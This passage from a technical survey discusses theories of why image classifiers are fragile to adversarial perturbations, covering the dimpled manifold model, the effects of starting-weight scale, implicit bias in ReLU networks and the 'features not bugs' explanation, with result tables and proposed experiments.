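Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an explanation that covers curved data. In their account, training has two phases. The decision boundary starts in a random position and first moves very close to the image manifold. It then bends slightly away from each training image, forming shallow dimples that leave the image on the correct side. Shallow dimples are enough when the network's output has a steep slope perpendicular to the manifold, but this slope also means that a tiny perpendicular step takes an image across the boundary.

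In this account, training creates the steep slope, whereas in the subspace theorem the slope is left over from the starting weights. In one of the account's own illustrations, the data lie on a plane in three dimensions where the third input is always 0.5. Because that input is not zero, training changes its weights, much as it would change a constant term, so the slope off the plane can come from training.

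For real images, Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. The table shows the average distance to an adversarial example, relative to the distance for an unrestricted attack. The last column shows the distance expected along the manifold if the network were locally linear with a slope in a random direction.

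| Dataset | Attack off the manifold | Attack along the manifold | Along the manifold, random slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.03 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet | 1.02 | 5.7 | 6.5 |

Attacks off the manifold are clearly more effective, but the last column shows that this is mostly because there are more directions off the manifold than along it. The MNIST autoencoder uses 16 dimensions, which leaves 768 directions off the manifold, so even a randomly oriented slope would lie mostly off it. Only the CIFAR-10 network is more sensitive to a typical direction off the manifold than to one along it. Random weights left over from initialization could produce much the same figures as a boundary that clings to the manifold.

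The estimate of the manifold is also rough. Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between CIFAR-10 images and their reconstructions, about 26 times the length of a typical successful attack.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, compared random perturbations of equal size along and off the manifold, so off-manifold directions gained no advantage from being more numerous. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 using several methods that encourage robustness, at many strengths. With little or no such training, the network was more sensitive off the manifold than along it, which agrees with the CIFAR-10 row of the table.

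Stronger training first reduced sensitivity off the manifold, while sensitivity along it stayed almost constant. Only very strong training also reduced sensitivity along the manifold, and accuracy then dropped sharply. Srinivas and colleagues explain this by splitting a penalty on the slope into two parts. The part along the manifold conflicts with fitting the labels, but the part off it does not, so training can reduce the off-manifold part with almost no harm to the fit. Ridge removes the untrained component of a linear model for the same reason.

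These experiments show that sensitivity off the manifold is unnecessary and easy to remove, but they don't show that it comes from the starting weights. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (2026) suggests that batch normalisation contributes to it. In networks with batch normalisation, noise that left the image subspace caused errors earlier than equally strong noise within it. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, matching networks without batch normalisation usually lost accuracy more gradually.

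### Training can create fragility within the data subspace

In other cases, the starting weights do not cause the fragility. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) studied two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another. Melamed and colleagues summarise the result as follows: for every network that gradient flow could converge to, a small perturbation of each training input changes the prediction. The result assumes infinitely long training and a strictly limited number of examples. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), by Frei, Vardi and colleagues, extends it to clustered data, where the trained network predicts new inputs well but is still vulnerable to small perturbations.

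Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, explain what goes wrong. Suppose there are K clusters, whose centres are perpendicular vectors μ₁, …, μ_K of length 1. The first K₁ clusters have the label +1 and the other K₂ have the label −1. They conjecture that the hidden units learn only the average direction of each class, so that up to scale the network computes

max(0, Σ₊ μ_k·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μ_k·x),

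where the first sum runs over the positive clusters and the second over the negative ones.

At a positive centre, the output is 1. An attacker can lower the input by 1/K along every positive centre and raise it by 1/K along every negative one. The first sum then falls by K₁/K and the second rises by K₂/K, which brings the output to zero. The perturbation has K components of size 1/K, so its length is 1/√K, or about 0.22 with 20 clusters. The centres are √2 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest centre withstands perturbations of up to about 0.71.

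No linear model could withstand more than 1/√K either, because it needs a weight of at least 1 along each positive centre and at most −1 along each negative one. A ReLU network could do better by giving each cluster its own hidden unit, active only near that cluster, but training does not produce this solution.

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves the conjecture about averaging for gradient descent in a similar setting. The proof assumes small starting weights, so a small start does not prevent this kind of fragility. The perturbation lies in the span of the cluster centres, where the data do vary, and the untrained component does not contribute to it.

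If the labels identify the individual cluster instead of only the class, the network provably learns each centre separately and becomes about as robust as possible. More detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

### Changing the network can make training find a robust solution

To remedy this, Min and Vidal replace the ReLU with a polynomial version. For inputs of length 1, it multiplies each hidden unit's ReLU output by cos^(p−1) θ, where θ is the angle between the input and the unit's weights. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU. A larger p favours units that point at a single cluster, and it makes many small changes add up to much less. In the example with 20 clusters, suppose that eight are negative, each with its own hidden unit, and that the attack raises each unit's weighted sum by 0.05. These increases add up to 0.4 under an ordinary ReLU, but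 with p = 3 the network uses their cubes, which add up to 0.001.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, prove that for p above 2, gradient flow without adversarial examples reaches a network that withstands almost any perturbation shorter than 0.71. No classifier can do better on these data. In their experiments, making the ReLU network deeper or using another standard activation function did not produce the same robustness.

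The proof needs tightly packed clusters and extremely small starting weights. The starting scale is of order α^(8K), where α measures the spread within a cluster and K is the number of clusters. For α = 0.1 and 20 clusters, that is about 10⁻¹⁶⁰. The hidden units must also start clearly closer to one cluster centre than to the others. Random starts do not satisfy this condition, although training from them worked in the experiments.

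They call a small start critical because, when the data lie near a low-dimensional subspace, large starting weights leave adversarial examples outside it. Robustness in this setting also requires a suitable nonlinear step, to prevent fragility within the subspace. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also uses cluster structure, but builds a classifier with guaranteed robustness from it instead of relying on training to find one.

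Even when training does lead to the most robust boundary, the starting weights can delay it. Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network with two hidden units and two training points, at −1 and +1, for which the most robust boundary is at zero. During training, the boundary's position shrinks toward zero roughly as c/log t, where the constant c depends on the starting weights. If c is 1, the boundary is still about 0.1 from zero at time 22,000 and doesn't come within 0.01 until about time 10⁴³.

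### Do networks rely on predictive but fragile features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offer a rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that adversarial perturbations exploit patterns that help to predict the label but that people do not notice. A linear model can show the same effect. In the earlier example, where two classes differ only in a weak second input of +0.1 or −0.1, changing that input by slightly more than 0.1 can flip its sign, so that it indicates the other class.

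Shamir and colleagues describe the main experiment in a simplified form with two classes, cats and guacamole. The experimenters train one network normally and use it to alter every training image so that this network assigns the image to the other class. They then train a second network on only the altered images, using the other class as the label, so an image that still looks like a cat is labeled guacamole. The second network nevertheless classifies many of the unaltered test images correctly.

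Leftover starting weights alone would give the opposite result. In the running example, let s be the pattern of signs on the hundred dead inputs, so the first model's weights are (1, 0.1s). An L2 attack on the +1 example can move it to (0.4, −0.06s), where the output is −0.2. The second model is trained from zero on this point with the label −1 and its mirror image with the label +1, and it learns the weights (−0.77, 0.115s). It gets every label wrong on the original examples, where the dead inputs are zero. Leftover weights cannot supply information about real images of the other class, so the second network's success shows that the perturbations contained such information.

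Shamir and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The attack shifts cat and guacamole images to opposite sides of the manifold. The second network's boundary first moves close to the shifted images and then bends to fit the wrong labels, which leaves it near the first network's boundary. They consider this compatible with the other explanation and link the fragile features to directions off the manifold. But a feature that helps predict the label must vary in the data, so it can't lie entirely in directions absent from the data.

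Several tests can distinguish leftover weights from fragile features.

| Test | Expected if leftover weights are the cause | Expected if fragile features are the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Use one network's perturbation on another with an independent start | Usually fails | Often works |
| Shrink the starting weights and train to the same loss | Attacks must be larger | Little change |
| Remove the attacked directions from all inputs | Accuracy stays the same | Accuracy falls |
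| Train a new network on attacked images with the wrong labels | Wrong on original images | Often right on original images |

The averaged directions in the cluster model belong in the last column, because they help to predict the label.

The evidence so far supports each explanation in different settings. Perturbations that fool one network often fool others trained independently, which leftover weights cannot explain, and Shamir and colleagues call this the main open problem for their model. But Melamed and colleagues found that shrinking the starting weights made networks more robust when the data was confined to a subspace. When Bhagoji and colleagues projected out the directions in which the data varied weakly, the models became harder to fool but slightly less accurate, so those directions contained some useful information and also accounted for much of the fragility.

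A more decisive experiment would train standard image networks on unprojected images, varying only the scale of the starting weights. It would measure the smallest successful attack separately along directions in which the images vary a lot and directions in which they vary little, and test whether each attack also works on networks with other random starts. If smaller starting weights mainly weakened the attacks that do not transfer, those attacks probably came from leftover weights, and the remaining attacks would need another explanation.
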